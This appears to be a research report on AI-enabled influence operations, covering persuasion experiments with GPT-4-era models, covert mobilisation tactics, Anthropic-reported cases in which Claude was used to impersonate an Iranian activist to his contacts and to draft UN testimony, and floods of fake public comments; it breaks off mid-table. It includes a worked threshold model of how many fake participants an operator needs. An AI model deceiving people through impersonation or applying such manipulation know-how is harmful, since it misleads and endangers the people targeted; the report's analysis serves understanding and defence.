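Warning people that ads are targeted at them may not help much. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, showed people a pop-up warning alongside personality-matched ads, and the ads kept their persuasive advantage. Matz and colleagues likewise found that telling people an AI had tailored the ads to personality types made no significant difference.

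Hackenburg and Margetts ran a larger test that measured opinions directly. Their 8,587 American participants first reported details such as age, religion, occupation and party. GPT-4 then wrote messages of about 200 words, each arguing for a position on one of four issues. Some participants read a message based on one to nine of their own attributes, others read one based on deliberately wrong attributes, and a third group read one written without personal information. A control group read no message.

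The untargeted messages moved opinion by 6.20 percentage points, the targeted ones by 4.83 and the wrongly targeted ones by 3.12. The difference between targeted and untargeted messages was not statistically significant (P = 0.226). Each extra attribute used for targeting added only 0.13 points, which was also not significant. Results varied by issue, and on sanctions against China, targeted messages did clearly worse than untargeted ones, at 7.29 points against 11.94.

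Hackenburg and Margetts suggest three explanations. The best argument on these issues may depend little on the reader, GPT-4 may be wrong about what particular groups believe, or its messages may stereotype a group and put its members off. Even a campaign with perfect data would then face the wrong-message problem in the worked example. Participants were also 3 percentage points more likely to identify a targeted message as AI-written.

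*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) measured a small action, donating money, which is closer to the goal of a mobilisation campaign. Participants saw six posts asking for donations to cancer charities and could give away any part of a ten-cent bonus. GPT-4.5 and human writers had each written some posts for people with one of 24 combinations of age, sex, politics and religiosity, and others for a general audience. Every participant saw two posts written for people like them, two generic ones and two written for people quite different from them.

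In the first experiment, with 658 people, personalised posts raised no more money than generic ones. In the second, with 642, personalised posts received 13.7% of the bonus and generic posts 11.1%, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. Both experiments used the same AI-written posts, but the human writers in the second wrote for people like themselves and competed for a prize. The analysis found no significant difference in the effect of personalisation between human and AI posts, so the gain cannot be attributed to either type specifically. Participants in the second experiment rated the generic and personalised AI posts almost identically, at 4.94 and 4.93 out of 7, so the result is weak evidence for AI personalisation in particular.

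### Experiments with conversations

Live debate produced a more positive result. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate for ten minutes against either another participant or GPT-4. Half of the opponents could see six facts about the person they were debating: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Compared with human opponents who had no data, GPT-4 with data raised the odds that people would end up agreeing more with their opponent by 81.2%. (The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not.)

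That figure combines the effect of replacing a human with an AI and the effect of giving the AI the data. GPT-4 without data raised the odds by 21.9% over the same human baseline, an increase that could be due to chance. Dividing one odds ratio by the other puts the gain from the data at roughly 49%, and the direct comparison only just reached significance (P = 0.04). Human debaters given the same data were not measurably more persuasive. On topics where people already held strong opinions, even GPT-4 with data had no significant advantage over humans, and political campaigns probably care most about those topics.

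The combined figure is easy to misread. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites the 81.2% as the advantage over a persuader without personal data, but omits that this persuader was human. Its experiment also personalises the text in every AI condition, so it cannot measure what personalisation adds.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) tested both single messages and conversations in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. One study (1,862 people) was about immigration, and another (1,819 people) was about the teaching of political topics in schools. GPT-4 gave each person a generic message, a message tailored to their background and views, or a six-turn conversation in which it either argued its case or drew out the person's own reasons for doubt.

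Almost every approach moved opinion by about 2.5 to 4 points, except the conversation that drew out doubts, which had no clear effect on opinions about immigration. Neither personalisation nor conversation was clearly more persuasive than the generic message, though the studies were too small to reliably detect an advantage of less than about 2 points.

Other conversational studies do not isolate the effect of personalisation. In Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues' *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?* (2026), GPT-4o talked with Americans about transgender rights in terms that suited each person's moral values, and their support for those rights rose. A good generic conversation might have worked as well, so the result does not show that personalisation caused the rise.

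### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement about how well targeting works comes from what it is compared with. In the example where renters and homeowners respond differently, targeting gains 1.5 points over the best single message, 2 points over a message chosen at random and 4 points over a deliberately wrong one. Simchon and colleagues' estimate rises from 2,490 people to 11,405 when targeting is compared with the worst possible match. Hackenburg and Margetts' results for messages about NATO could support either side. Targeted messages moved opinion by 5.62 points, far more than the 0.96 for wrongly targeted ones but less than the 8.37 for untargeted ones. For a campaign deciding whether to pay for data, the relevant comparison is with the best untargeted message it could send instead.

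Researchers also disagree about which data matters. Teeny and Matz argued in a letter that simple demographic facts were too crude and that Hackenburg and Margetts should have expected no gain from using them. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts answered that party, race and age strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns can obtain these facts, unlike personality scores. Crude data cannot fully explain the lack of a gain, since Salvi and colleagues found one using only six such facts. A fuller profile does not always help either. When Matz and colleagues gave ChatGPT several personality traits at once, it wrote a sentence for each, and the researchers went back to using one trait.

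Useful information may also come from the exchange itself. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) reports that replies adapted to their context can persuade better than generic ones. A conversation gives a model more chances to use what it knows, which could explain why Salvi and colleagues found a gain from personalisation and Hackenburg and Margetts did not. Argyle and colleagues' results do not settle this, because their arguing chatbot always had the person's background. A much larger 2025 study of political chatbots found that personalisation added little.

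The results also depend on what researchers measure, because matching a message to a person changes ratings of an ad more readily than opinions or spending. When Matz and colleagues showed each person only one version of an ad, those who saw the matching version rated it higher but were not significantly more willing to pay. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes the same pattern in experiments on charitable giving, where changes in a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality affected trust and empathy without consistently changing donations.

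Nearly all of these experiments test targeting under easier conditions than a covert campaign would face. Participants usually supplied their own details, so the profiles were accurate, and the researchers showed them the message directly. An operator like BBS has to work from records that may be old or wrong, and can't be sure that the right voter will see the post.

The experiments may still understate what newer systems can do, because they used language models from early 2025 or before. Hackenburg and Margetts described their result as a lower bound, and *Coordinated online manipulation in the era of generative AI*, a November 2026 review, regards the later evidence as stronger than the early doubts about AI microtargeting. Today's models probably understand particular groups better and may produce arguments for them that nobody has tried. But they also write better generic messages,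 and collecting personal data is worthwhile only if personalised messages work better than those.

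## How campaigns turn an audience into participants

A well-targeted message usually gives its reader an opinion at most. To get people to act together, a campaign has to direct them to the same place and time, or at least the same target, and few people will follow such instructions from a stranger's post. Operators therefore tend to make contact, earn some trust, and ask for something small before they announce a shared time and target and ask for something larger.

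Campaigns often skip steps. An advertisement for a rally goes straight to the time and place, and a paid recruit only needs to trust that the money will arrive. But the full sequence lets people select themselves by responding, so the operator spends almost no time or money on those who ignore the first message and can concentrate on those who answer.

### Contact, trust and the small request

An Iran-linked network that Meta disrupted in March 2026 is an example of the early steps. According to The Record (2026), its Instagram personas built relationships with American users before gradually bringing in politics. The personas included a political scientist, a women's rights activist and a satirical cartoonist. They had detailed backstories, and several of their profile photographs were AI-generated.

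False personas matter most at this stage, because they give a stranger a reason to write and suggest a common cause. Faked popularity also helps. A second layer of accounts amplified the network's posts, so anyone deciding whether to reply would see a commentator who seemed to have readers. Language models reduce the labor involved, because software can keep up hundreds of convincing conversations at once, while a person can manage only a few.

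A well-known experiment supports starting with a small request. In 1966 the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser reported asking Californian householders to put a large, ugly billboard about careful driving on their front lawns. About 17% of those who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 76% of those whom a different researcher had asked two weeks before to display a tiny sign on the same subject. Later reviews found a much smaller average effect, and many replications found none, so an operator can't rely on one click to make people more likely to agree to the next request. A small request still helps the operator by identifying the people who respond, and asking people to send a prewritten comment to a regulator can do the same.

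### The rallies of 2016

Special counsel Robert Mueller's 2019 report on Russian interference in the 2016 American election gives the fullest account of the whole sequence. Mueller found that the Internet Research Agency, a troll farm in St Petersburg, organised dozens of rallies in the United States, beginning with a Confederate rally in November 2015.

The staff used an established Facebook group or Twitter account to announce an event, then sent large numbers of followers direct messages asking them to come. Among those who showed interest, they looked for an American to act as coordinator. The coordinator could appear in person, which made up for the main weakness of a false persona. The operator, still posing as an American, would claim to have another commitment or to be elsewhere in the country. The staff then told journalists about the event and referred them to the coordinator, and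 afterwards posted photographs and videos of it on their accounts.

Some requests were smaller and stranger. In May 2016, staff at the Internet Research Agency persuaded an American to stand outside the White House with a sign wishing "Dear Boss" a happy 55th birthday. Yevgeny Prigozhin, who funded the agency, turned 55 three days later. Whatever the sign's purpose, the staff learned that an American would do something odd in public because an online acquaintance had asked.

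According to a federal indictment of February 2018, they also paid one American to build a cage on a flatbed truck and another to dress as Hillary Clinton in a prison uniform for a set of pro-Trump rallies in Florida. Their advertisements for the rallies reached about 59,000 Facebook users in the state, according to the indictment, and more than 8,300 clicked.

Turnout is much harder to establish than reach. Facebook told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the agency's pages had created 129 events. About 338,300 accounts viewed them, 25,800 marked themselves as interested, and 62,500 said they would go, or about 480 per event. The company had no data on whether the events took place. Mueller's report says only that some rallies appeared to draw few people, if any, while others drew hundreds.

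On 21 May 2016, Heart of Texas, one of the agency's Facebook groups, called a protest against Islam outside an Islamic centre in Houston. United Muslims of America, another of its groups, called a rally in support of the centre at the same place and time. According to local reports, about a dozen people joined the protest and several dozen joined the rally. Senator Richard Burr, who chaired the committee, said the two events had cost the Russians about $200. These were among the smaller rallies, but the agency had brought two hostile groups face to face, which Nimmo gives as an example of a credible risk of violence.

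The largest crowd came after the election. On 12 November the agency promoted a march in New York under the slogan "Trump is NOT my President", and press reports put attendance at between 5,000 and 10,000. It also called a rally for Trump's supporters in the city on the same day. But New Yorkers had already been protesting against the election result for several days without Russian help, and many of the marchers would probably have joined another demonstration. The agency could fairly claim to have chosen a time and place, but it's much less clear that people marched because of its promotion.

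### Why visible numbers matter

Facebook showed each user how many others planned to attend an event. That number can affect the decision to go, because most people in a crowd of two thousand avoid the embarrassment, and sometimes the danger, of protesting with only one other person.

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, turned this observation into a model. Each person chooses between two options, such as joining a riot or staying out, and the costs and benefits depend on how many others choose each. A person joins once the benefits of joining exceed the costs, and their threshold is the number of others who must join before that happens. Someone with a threshold of 0 will start alone, and someone with a threshold of 50 waits for 50 others.

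F(n) is the number of people whose threshold is n or lower. If n people are visibly taking part now, F(n) people will take part at the next step. The crowd stops growing when F(n) = n, a point Granovetter calls the equilibrium.

His best-known example has 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined. A second group is identical except that the person with threshold 1 has a threshold of 2 instead. The first person starts but nobody joins, even though the average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51.

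Suppose an operator adds f fake participants who everyone believes are real. If n real people are taking part, the visible crowd is n + f, so the number of real participants at the next step is F(n + f).

| Thresholds in the group | Fake participants | Real participants at each step | Final number of real participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, … 99 | 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4, … | 100 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, … 99 | 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 1 |
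| 0, 2, 2, 3, … 99 | 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7, … | 100 |

In the last row, the fake participant and the person with threshold 0 make a visible crowd of two. Both people with threshold 2 then join, which makes a visible crowd of four, three of them real. The people with thresholds 3 and 4 join next, and so on until all 100 have joined.

The operator could delete the fake account as soon as three real people had joined, because three are enough for the person with threshold 3. A platform that removed the account after that point would not stop the crowd from growing. In practice, some participants might leave if they learned they had been misled, but the model does not include that possibility.

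The same reasoning gives the number of fakes an operator needs for any group. If the thresholds from lowest to highest are t₁, t₂ and so on, the k-th person sees k − 1 real participants and f fake ones, and joins if k − 1 + f is at least tₖ. Everyone therefore joins if f is at least the largest value of tₖ − (k − 1). In the second group, that value is 2 − 1 = 1 for the second person and 0 for everyone else, so one fake is enough.

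### When fake participants fail

The example is deliberately fragile. Each person waits for exactly one more participant than the person before, so a single gap in the thresholds stops the spread, and one fake participant is enough to restart it. A real group may have a much wider gap. If one person has a threshold of 0 and the other 99 all have a threshold of 30, then 28 fakes bring in nobody new and 29 bring in everybody. Creating 29 accounts is easy, but the operator can't see anyone's threshold, so they don't know whether they need 29 or 29,000. No number of fakes will recruit people who would refuse to join a crowd of any size.

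The model also assumes that everybody sees every participant and gives each the same weight. People deciding whether to take a serious risk may count only those they know, in which case a thousand strangers' accounts would not influence them. Readers who know that fake accounts are common may also discount everyone they see taking part, including the real people, and this could stop a sincere movement as well as a fraudulent one.

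Fake participants work best online, where both the action and the evidence for it are on a screen. They work less well for street protests, because someone drawn by inflated numbers on an event page may arrive to find few people there and can then go home.

A fake participant may also be unnecessary. In the first group, all 100 people join without one, though an operator with accounts in the crowd might take the credit. Chance can also have the same effect as a fake participant. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) revisited Granovetter's model and found that a small amount of randomness in how individuals behave can make the outcome depend less on small changes in who belongs to the group.

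The second group shows why. Suppose that each of the two people with a threshold of 2 has a 5% chance each day of joining early, when only one person is taking part. Over 20 days, there is about an 87% chance (1 − 0.95⁴⁰) that at least one of them does, and everyone else then follows. The fake participant would mainly have made a likely outcome happen sooner.

One recent campaign gave people a precise time and target, but the danger set a very high threshold for joining. While Israel was bombing Evin prison in Tehran in June 2025, a network of more than 50 fake X accounts posted about the strike, shared an AI-generated video of it and urged people to go there and free the inmates. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, exposed the network that October. *AI-Enabled Influence Operation Against Iran* (Schneier, 2025) quotes Citizen Lab's assessment that an Israeli government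 agency, or a subcontractor under close supervision, was most probably running the network. Some posts received tens of thousands of views, but Citizen Lab found little organic engagement, and there is no public evidence that a crowd answered the call.

### The cloned activist

Personal ties seem to matter most when the risk is high. The sociologist Doug McAdam studied applicants to Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi, and found that those with strong ties to other volunteers were more likely to go. An operator who wants people to take risks may therefore gain more from one real person's friendships than from a crowd of fake supporters.

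The operators of the Iranian exile operation that Anthropic uncovered took over such friendships. Anthropic linked the operators to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK) and its political front, the National Council of Resistance of Iran. The MEK took part in the 1979 revolution, then fell out with the new Islamic Republic, attacked its officials and moved its own leadership abroad.

The operators had their shared AI agent clone an activist's personal Telegram account. Claude read about 8,400 of his posts to copy his writing style, and an operator told it in Persian that it was now the activist. The operators then used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise that AI was involved. At one point, more than 30 of them received the same invented news flash at once.

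The operators used the conversations to collect data as well as to persuade. They analysed 51,944 archived messages to write psychological dossiers on dozens of named people in Iran. Separately, they scraped more than 500 social media channels and grouped people by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history. The operators could find out who might be receptive by asking, in the voice of somebody the person already trusted, while a campaign aimed at strangers has to guess.

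Anthropic does not say whether the activist had agreed to this. Even if he had authorised the assistant his contacts were talking to, they would still have been wrong about who was reading and keeping their replies. That mistake could be dangerous, because Iran has executed people it accused of working with the MEK.

The operation also hid its affiliation in public. Its Instagram accounts didn't mention the Mojahedin in their first posts, which made the material look like neutral news. AI-generated presenters, designed to look like ordinary Iranians, promoted the ten-point plan of Maryam Rajavi, the council's president. The operators replaced "Woman, Life, Freedom", the slogan of the 2022 protests, with the group's own version, "Woman, Resistance, Freedom". A supporter of the original protests could easily have shared such a post without knowing whose slogan it was.

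Anthropic describes the operation as an effort to "recruit inside Iran", but does not report that anyone joined, attended or did anything as a result. It rated the operation Category 2 and could not confirm how much genuine engagement the amplifying accounts drew. The link to the MEK is better supported, since at least four of the people involved worked for the council's official media outlets. Anthropic saw the approval committee as a sign of central direction, but could not verify how much control the leadership had.

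Hanif Heidarnejad writes in *گزارش آنتروپیک درباره عملیات نفوذ آنلاین منتسب به مجاهدین خلق* (2026), a Persian article for Gooya News, that the MEK had taken no position on the findings by mid-September. Heidarnejad also notes that in 2021 Facebook removed 128 accounts, 41 pages and 21 groups that it linked to the MEK in Albania, where the group has its main camp.

In October, a news site that covers the group favourably published a more combative response. Aslani (2026), in *Responsible Statecraft's selective attack on Iran's opposition conceals Tehran's AI operations*, accused an American magazine of using the case to draw attention away from the Iranian government's own activities. The article was not an official reply. Anthropic's report also covered Tehran, linking three accounts to Iranian state propaganda institutions.

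### Witnesses for the United Nations

Some actions need almost no participants. In the operation that Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, the operator used Claude to write complete testimony for two named people to deliver at the 62nd session of the UN Human Rights Council. The operator borrowed the identity of a real Sudanese human rights organisation for the speeches and made sure that neither mentioned the UAE.

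The omission was important because of the war in Sudan between the army and the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group. Al-Monitor's *Anthropic says UAE-linked AI op targeted UN experts over Sudan* (2026) explains that UN experts and others have accused the UAE of supporting the paramilitaries, which the UAE denies. Diplomats might take the testimony seriously because it seemed to come from two independent Sudanese witnesses, but they would have had good reason to discount it had they known that a government with a stake in the conflict wrote it.

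Granovetter's model explains little about this kind of action. A council judges testimony by who the witness is and what they have seen, so two credible people can carry more weight than 300 accounts. The operator had the accounts as well, and internal documents described the network's apparent independence as its "greatest strategic asset". The operator also compiled dossiers on UN Special Rapporteurs, the independent experts who report to the council, after they criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan, so the plan was to undermine hostile witnesses as well as supply friendly ones.

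It is unclear whether anyone delivered the testimony, because Anthropic's report is inconsistent. Its summary of trends refers to testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session". The detailed account describes delivery only as the goal and states that Anthropic could not confirm whether any of the testimony reached its intended audience. *Anthropic flags UAE-linked misuse of AI targeting the Muslim Brotherhood* (Sergie, 2026) also describes the testimony as written for use at the UN. The cautious version is safer to rely on because it comes from the detailed account.

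Anthropic does not explain what the two speakers knew. They may have been paid, may have agreed with the message, or may never have heard of the plan, in which case the operator was preparing to use their names without consent.

### Paid recruits in Europe

A campaign that pays its recruits can skip most of the slow work of winning their trust. European prosecutors have brought a series of cases in which someone, often a young man with no political history, took a job from a stranger on Telegram or a similar app. The Associated Press counted 59 incidents between the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and March 2025 that Western officials had blamed on Russia or its allies. That total includes cyberattacks and propaganda as well as arson and vandalism, so it isn't a count of recruits.

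Dylan Earl's case is one of the best documented because it went through a British court. Earl, a young man from the English Midlands, contacted a Telegram account linked to the Wagner Group, the Russian mercenary organisation. In March 2024 he arranged an arson attack on a warehouse in east London that held supplies for Ukraine. Other men set the fire for money.

The messages followed the usual pattern of contact and then a larger request. The handler praised Earl as "our dagger in Europe" and recommended a television series about Soviet spies as a manual. After the warehouse fire, the two discussed burning a restaurant and a wine shop in central London and kidnapping their owner, a Russian critic of the Kremlin. Police arrested Earl before he could carry out these plans, and in October 2025 a judge sentenced him to 17 years in prison.

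Other jobs are public stunts meant to mislead the people who see them. Before the German election of February 2025, vandals made to look like climate activists blocked the exhaust pipes of more than 270 cars with construction foam. They left stickers that showed Robert Habeck, the Green candidate for chancellor, with the words "Be greener!" *Der Spiegel* reported that suspects had told police about a contact who gave instructions over the messaging app Viber and promised €100 for each car. A few paid men had impersonated a political movement, so the organizers did not need to recruit any environmentalists.

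Paris has had several similar cases. In October 2025, a court there sentenced four Bulgarian men to two to four years in prison over red handprints painted on the city's Holocaust memorial. One said he had taken part for €1,000. After somebody stencilled Stars of David on Parisian buildings in 2023, the French foreign ministry said that 1,095 automated accounts connected to Doppelganger had spread the pictures in 2,589 posts. Such a campaign needs both the stunt, to supply an image, and the online network, to make it look important.

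Paid recruits are sometimes deceived about the job itself. The *Guardian* reported in 2025 on a young Ukrainian who accepted an offer on Telegram to spray paint at a police station and found a bomb in the bag he had collected. He knew he was working for a stranger and had agreed to commit a minor crime, but he had not agreed to carry explosives or risk being killed by them.

No one has established that AI played a part in these recruitments. The published accounts describe human handlers who sent ordinary messages, sometimes through several layers of intermediaries. A language model could take over the early conversations, as the MEK-linked case demonstrates, and handlers may already use one to translate or write in better English. But automating conversation would probably not remove the main limits on this kind of campaign, because the handler still has to pay people, find targets and accept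 that amateurs make mistakes and get caught.

### Deceived, paid or already convinced

Participants in these cases acted for different reasons, and one useful distinction is whether they would still have acted if they had known who was asking. Many of the activist's contacts in Iran probably would not have, because they spoke freely to a man they thought they knew. Paid recruits vary. Earl sought out Wagner and knew whom he was working for, while somebody who fills exhaust pipes with foam for €100 may not know or care who is paying.

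Many people who attended the 2016 rallies probably belonged to a third group, the already convinced. They understood the cause they were supporting but were mistaken about who had organised the rallies. In 2018 a CNN reporter told a Florida woman who had promoted one of the pro-Trump rallies on Facebook that Russians had been behind it. She refused to believe it and said the people involved had been Trump supporters, which was largely true of the crowd.

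The threshold model also describes these people best. Someone with a threshold of 2 already wants to act and is waiting for two others to go first, so a false count of participants can get them to act without changing their opinions. Experiments that measure only shifts in opinion would miss this effect. It is also hard to detect from turnout, because a crowd of convinced people looks the same whether fake accounts brought them out or they would have come anyway.

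One event can involve all three motives. At the Florida rallies, the operators deceived the local organisers about who they were, paid two people for a piece of street theatre, and relied on a crowd that already supported the candidate. A platform can remove the false personas, but it can do little about the payments, which are a matter for banks and the police. It also has no good reason to act against the crowd.

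## How campaigns flood officials with public comments

A campaign can try to sway officials with written comments rather than street protests. Many governments must invite public comments before they change a rule, and legislators' offices count letters and petitions. Officials tend to read a large response as strong public feeling because most people never write. In Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, California state senator Christopher Cabaldon says that public engagement depends on opinions taking some effort to express, and that AI can reduce that effort to zero.

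Agencies rarely check who submits comments. Many accept any name typed into a form, and some accept anonymous comments, because consultations are meant partly to collect facts and arguments, which can be useful whoever sends them. American federal agencies must respond to the significant points in comments but need not follow the majority. Elected officials have more reason to count how many people take each side, since the senders may be voters. A flood of comments is therefore likely to matter most to local elected boards that normally hear from few people.

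### Three emails that look alike

Officials usually can't tell how an email in a resident's name was produced. The resident may have written it with help from software or clicked a link to send a message that a campaign had prepared, or somebody may have used the resident's name without consent.

Getting help to write a comment is an ordinary way to participate. *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, says generative AI makes it easier for individuals to draft comments. A prepared message is weaker evidence of strong feeling, because it shows only that someone agreed enough to click. A comment sent without the named person's consent is not evidence of what that person thinks.

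AI advocacy software makes prepared messages harder to recognise. CiviClick, a company in Washington, D.C., asks users how an issue would affect them and then tailors an email to their answers, according to QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026). The company also advertises an automatic message generator with randomised wording and unlimited subject lines, according to Wilkins's *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative*. As with the Kenyan operator's batches of posts, varied wording can make 500 letters from one campaign look individually written, even if every sender only clicked a button.

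Legislators do not seem to notice the difference between human and AI writing. In a field experiment published in 2023, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent more than 30,000 emails to about 7,000 American state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and the language model GPT-3 generated the rest. The response rate was less than 2 percentage points lower for the AI-generated emails.

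### The CiviClick campaign

The best-known recent dispute concerns the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In 2025 its board considered two rules that would have set targets for manufacturers' sales of zero-emission furnaces and water heaters, rising from 30% in 2027 to 90% in 2036, and charged fees of $50 to $500 for each gas appliance sold. Residents could still have bought gas appliances. The district estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths.

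Before the vote, the board received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules through CiviClick, while most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired CiviClick but has not said who paid for the campaign. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the parent company of the gas utility SoCalGas. This connection raises the question of whether the gas industry paid, but does not prove that it did.

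In *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*, a sponsored interview in Campaigns & Elections, Klink and CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said that CiviClick had contacted more than half a million people from its database of advocates. The district amended the rules halfway through the campaign, so the campaign started again and generated three times as many letters as before. If these two rounds account for all the emails, they produced roughly 5,000 and 15,000. Even if every email came from a different person, only about 4% of those contacted had to respond, so the total alone is not a sign of fabrication.

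Other details made the district's staff suspicious. One email thanked the executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Several messages supposedly from different people had the same CiviClick address, as Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* The shared address could be innocent, since an advocacy platform may send emails on its users' behalf. Nobody seems to have read the email to Nastri carefully before it went out, but a resident could still have authorised it.

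CiviClick denies sending any email without consent. Clevinger also denies that the company used AI in this campaign, though he confirmed that it offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. The *Los Angeles Times* investigation that exposed the campaign could not establish how AI had been used, although Government Technology republished it under the headline *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Clevinger had boasted in the sponsored interview of personalised messages rather than form letters, but ordinary templates can also produce personalised messages. Consent mattered more to the board, since a comment sent in somebody's name without permission is equally misleading whether a person or a language model wrote it.

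### What five replies can show

The district asked 172 people named on the comments whether they had sent or authorised them. Only five replied. Two confirmed their comments, and three said they knew nothing about them.

The three denials are good evidence that some comments were submitted without consent, although people sometimes forget that they clicked a link. They are almost useless for estimating how many such comments there were. If the five were a random sample of everyone who commented, the 95% confidence interval for the share submitted without consent would be about 15% to 95%, or roughly 3,000 to 19,000 of 20,000 comments.

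The five people who replied were probably not a random sample. People angry about the use of their name may be more likely to reply, which would make the problem look larger than it is. But if someone attached a real name to an invented email address, the district's question would never reach that person. The other 167 people did not reply, so the number who had not consented could be anywhere from 3 to 170 of the 172.

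A campaigner from the Sierra Club, an environmental group, separately reached four people on the list, and all four denied sending a comment. This adds to the evidence that the problem was real. But the group had supported the rules, and four people are again too few to show how widespread the problem was.

About 100 answers from a random sample would narrow the estimate to within 10 percentage points. At its actual reply rate, the district would have to contact about 3,400 people to get that many, and the bias from people who didn't reply would remain. Phone calls might get more answers. CiviClick's records could be better than either, if they show when each person agreed to send a message and an independent investigator can check them.

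### Why the emails may not have decided the vote

The board rejected the rules 7 to 5 on 6 June 2025. Agency insiders told the *Los Angeles Times* that the emails had almost certainly influenced the decision. An observer of the meeting recalled in Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026) that many board members mentioned concerned citizens when explaining their votes. One member, Carlos Rodriguez, said some constituents were "ready to run him out of town".

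Klink claimed that CiviClick had made "the ultimate difference", but he and Clevinger were advertising their work. Clevinger also said they had won by one vote. The rules failed 7–5, so one member switching sides would have produced a tie, and two would have had to switch for the rules to pass.

The board faced plenty of other pressure. Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* reports that a coalition including SoCalGas had persuaded officials from dozens of cities to oppose the rules. The US attorney in Los Angeles had threatened to sue, and a federal appeals court had already struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. More than 200 people, on both sides, signed up to speak at the meeting. Several members who voted no cited the cost to residents, and the board then voted 7–4 to consider weaker options. Legal Planet's *Why Did SoCal Air Regulators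 Reject Clean Air Rules?* (2025), written three days after the vote and months before the CiviClick story, explained the result without mentioning the emails.

Six of the seven members who voted no were local politicians from Orange, Riverside and San Bernardino counties. When asked where the campaign was aimed, Klink pointed to new housing in Riverside and San Bernardino. The voting pattern might reflect the campaign's success, but it might equally reflect voters' real worries about the cost of homes in those counties.

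Even if the emails changed votes, the unauthorised ones may not have been responsible. Some of the 20,000 emails came from residents who meant what they sent, and nobody knows whether those alone would have had the same effect.

### Investigations and a new law

In February 2026, environmental and health groups asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate, and published a search tool that lets residents check whether someone submitted a comment in their name (CleanTechnica, *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate*). The following month, 22 state and local officials made a similar request, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). Takemura reported in mid-March that no formal investigation had begun, and no prosecutor appears to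 have announced one since. No court has ruled on whether CiviClick or Klink did anything wrong.

The legislature moved faster, passing Cabaldon's SB 1159 with no votes against it in either chamber, and the governor approved it on 30 September 2026. As introduced, the bill specified that terms such as "person" and "member of the public" in several laws on public participation do not include AI systems, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1159* (2026). This helps an agency that receives comments from software acting on its own, but it would not have resolved the CiviClick dispute, which was about whether the residents named on the emails had agreed.

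### Fake comments before generative AI

Campaigns faked public comments by the million long before language models became common. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. Letitia James, New York's attorney general, concluded in 2021 that about 18 million were fake.

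Fake comments supported both sides of the debate. The broadband industry funded a campaign that produced about 8.5 million of them, mostly in favour of repeal. Its contractors used lead generators, companies that collect personal details by offering rewards such as gift cards. Many of these companies invented people's consent or reused details they already had. James found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, and later fined several lead generators. On the other side, one college student used simple software to submit about 7.7 million comments for net neutrality under made-up names.

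The lead generators' fraud shows that a client can pay for real supporters and receive fake ones. Klink says CiviClick guaranteed its results, and guaranteeing numbers gives any contractor an incentive to be less careful about how it reaches them. That is a reason to audit such contracts, but it isn't evidence that CiviClick broke its promise to use real people.

The British government judged that 76% of the 118,756 responses to its October 2023 vaping consultation were fraudulent. Among the rest, 79.6% supported its plans for disposable vapes, according to a University of Edinburgh study described by Black (2026) in *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* Nearly all the suspect responses opposed restrictions, so counting them would have reduced support to about 19%. The government still banned disposable vapes in 2025. Filling in multiple-choice answers does not require a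 language model, although press coverage blamed AI for the fake responses.

Recent allegations in the United States are smaller. In North Carolina in 2025, two county commissioners received emails supporting a gas pipeline, sent through CiviClick, a platform that advertises AI. When they replied, they learned that the supposed senders knew nothing about the emails. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people denied sending emails opposing air-quality rules. Those emails had come through Speak4, which also advertises AI.

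Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that a software company paid by the Bay Area Council, a business group, sent at least 85 letters to the region's air regulator. The oil company Chevron gave the Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. But a newspaper had already reported the ten denials in March, before that quarter began, so the donation cannot simply be treated as payment for those emails.

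### What agencies can check

An agency can ask for proof before it accepts a comment or investigate after a flood arrives. Staff at the Southern California district examined language patterns and technical data attached to the emails before contacting anyone. Repeated wording can reveal a common source, though AI rewriting makes the repetition harder to spot. An agency can't tell from repeated wording whether the senders consented, because genuine supporters of a campaign may all send the same letter.

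| Check | What it can establish | Cost to genuine participants |
|---|---|---|
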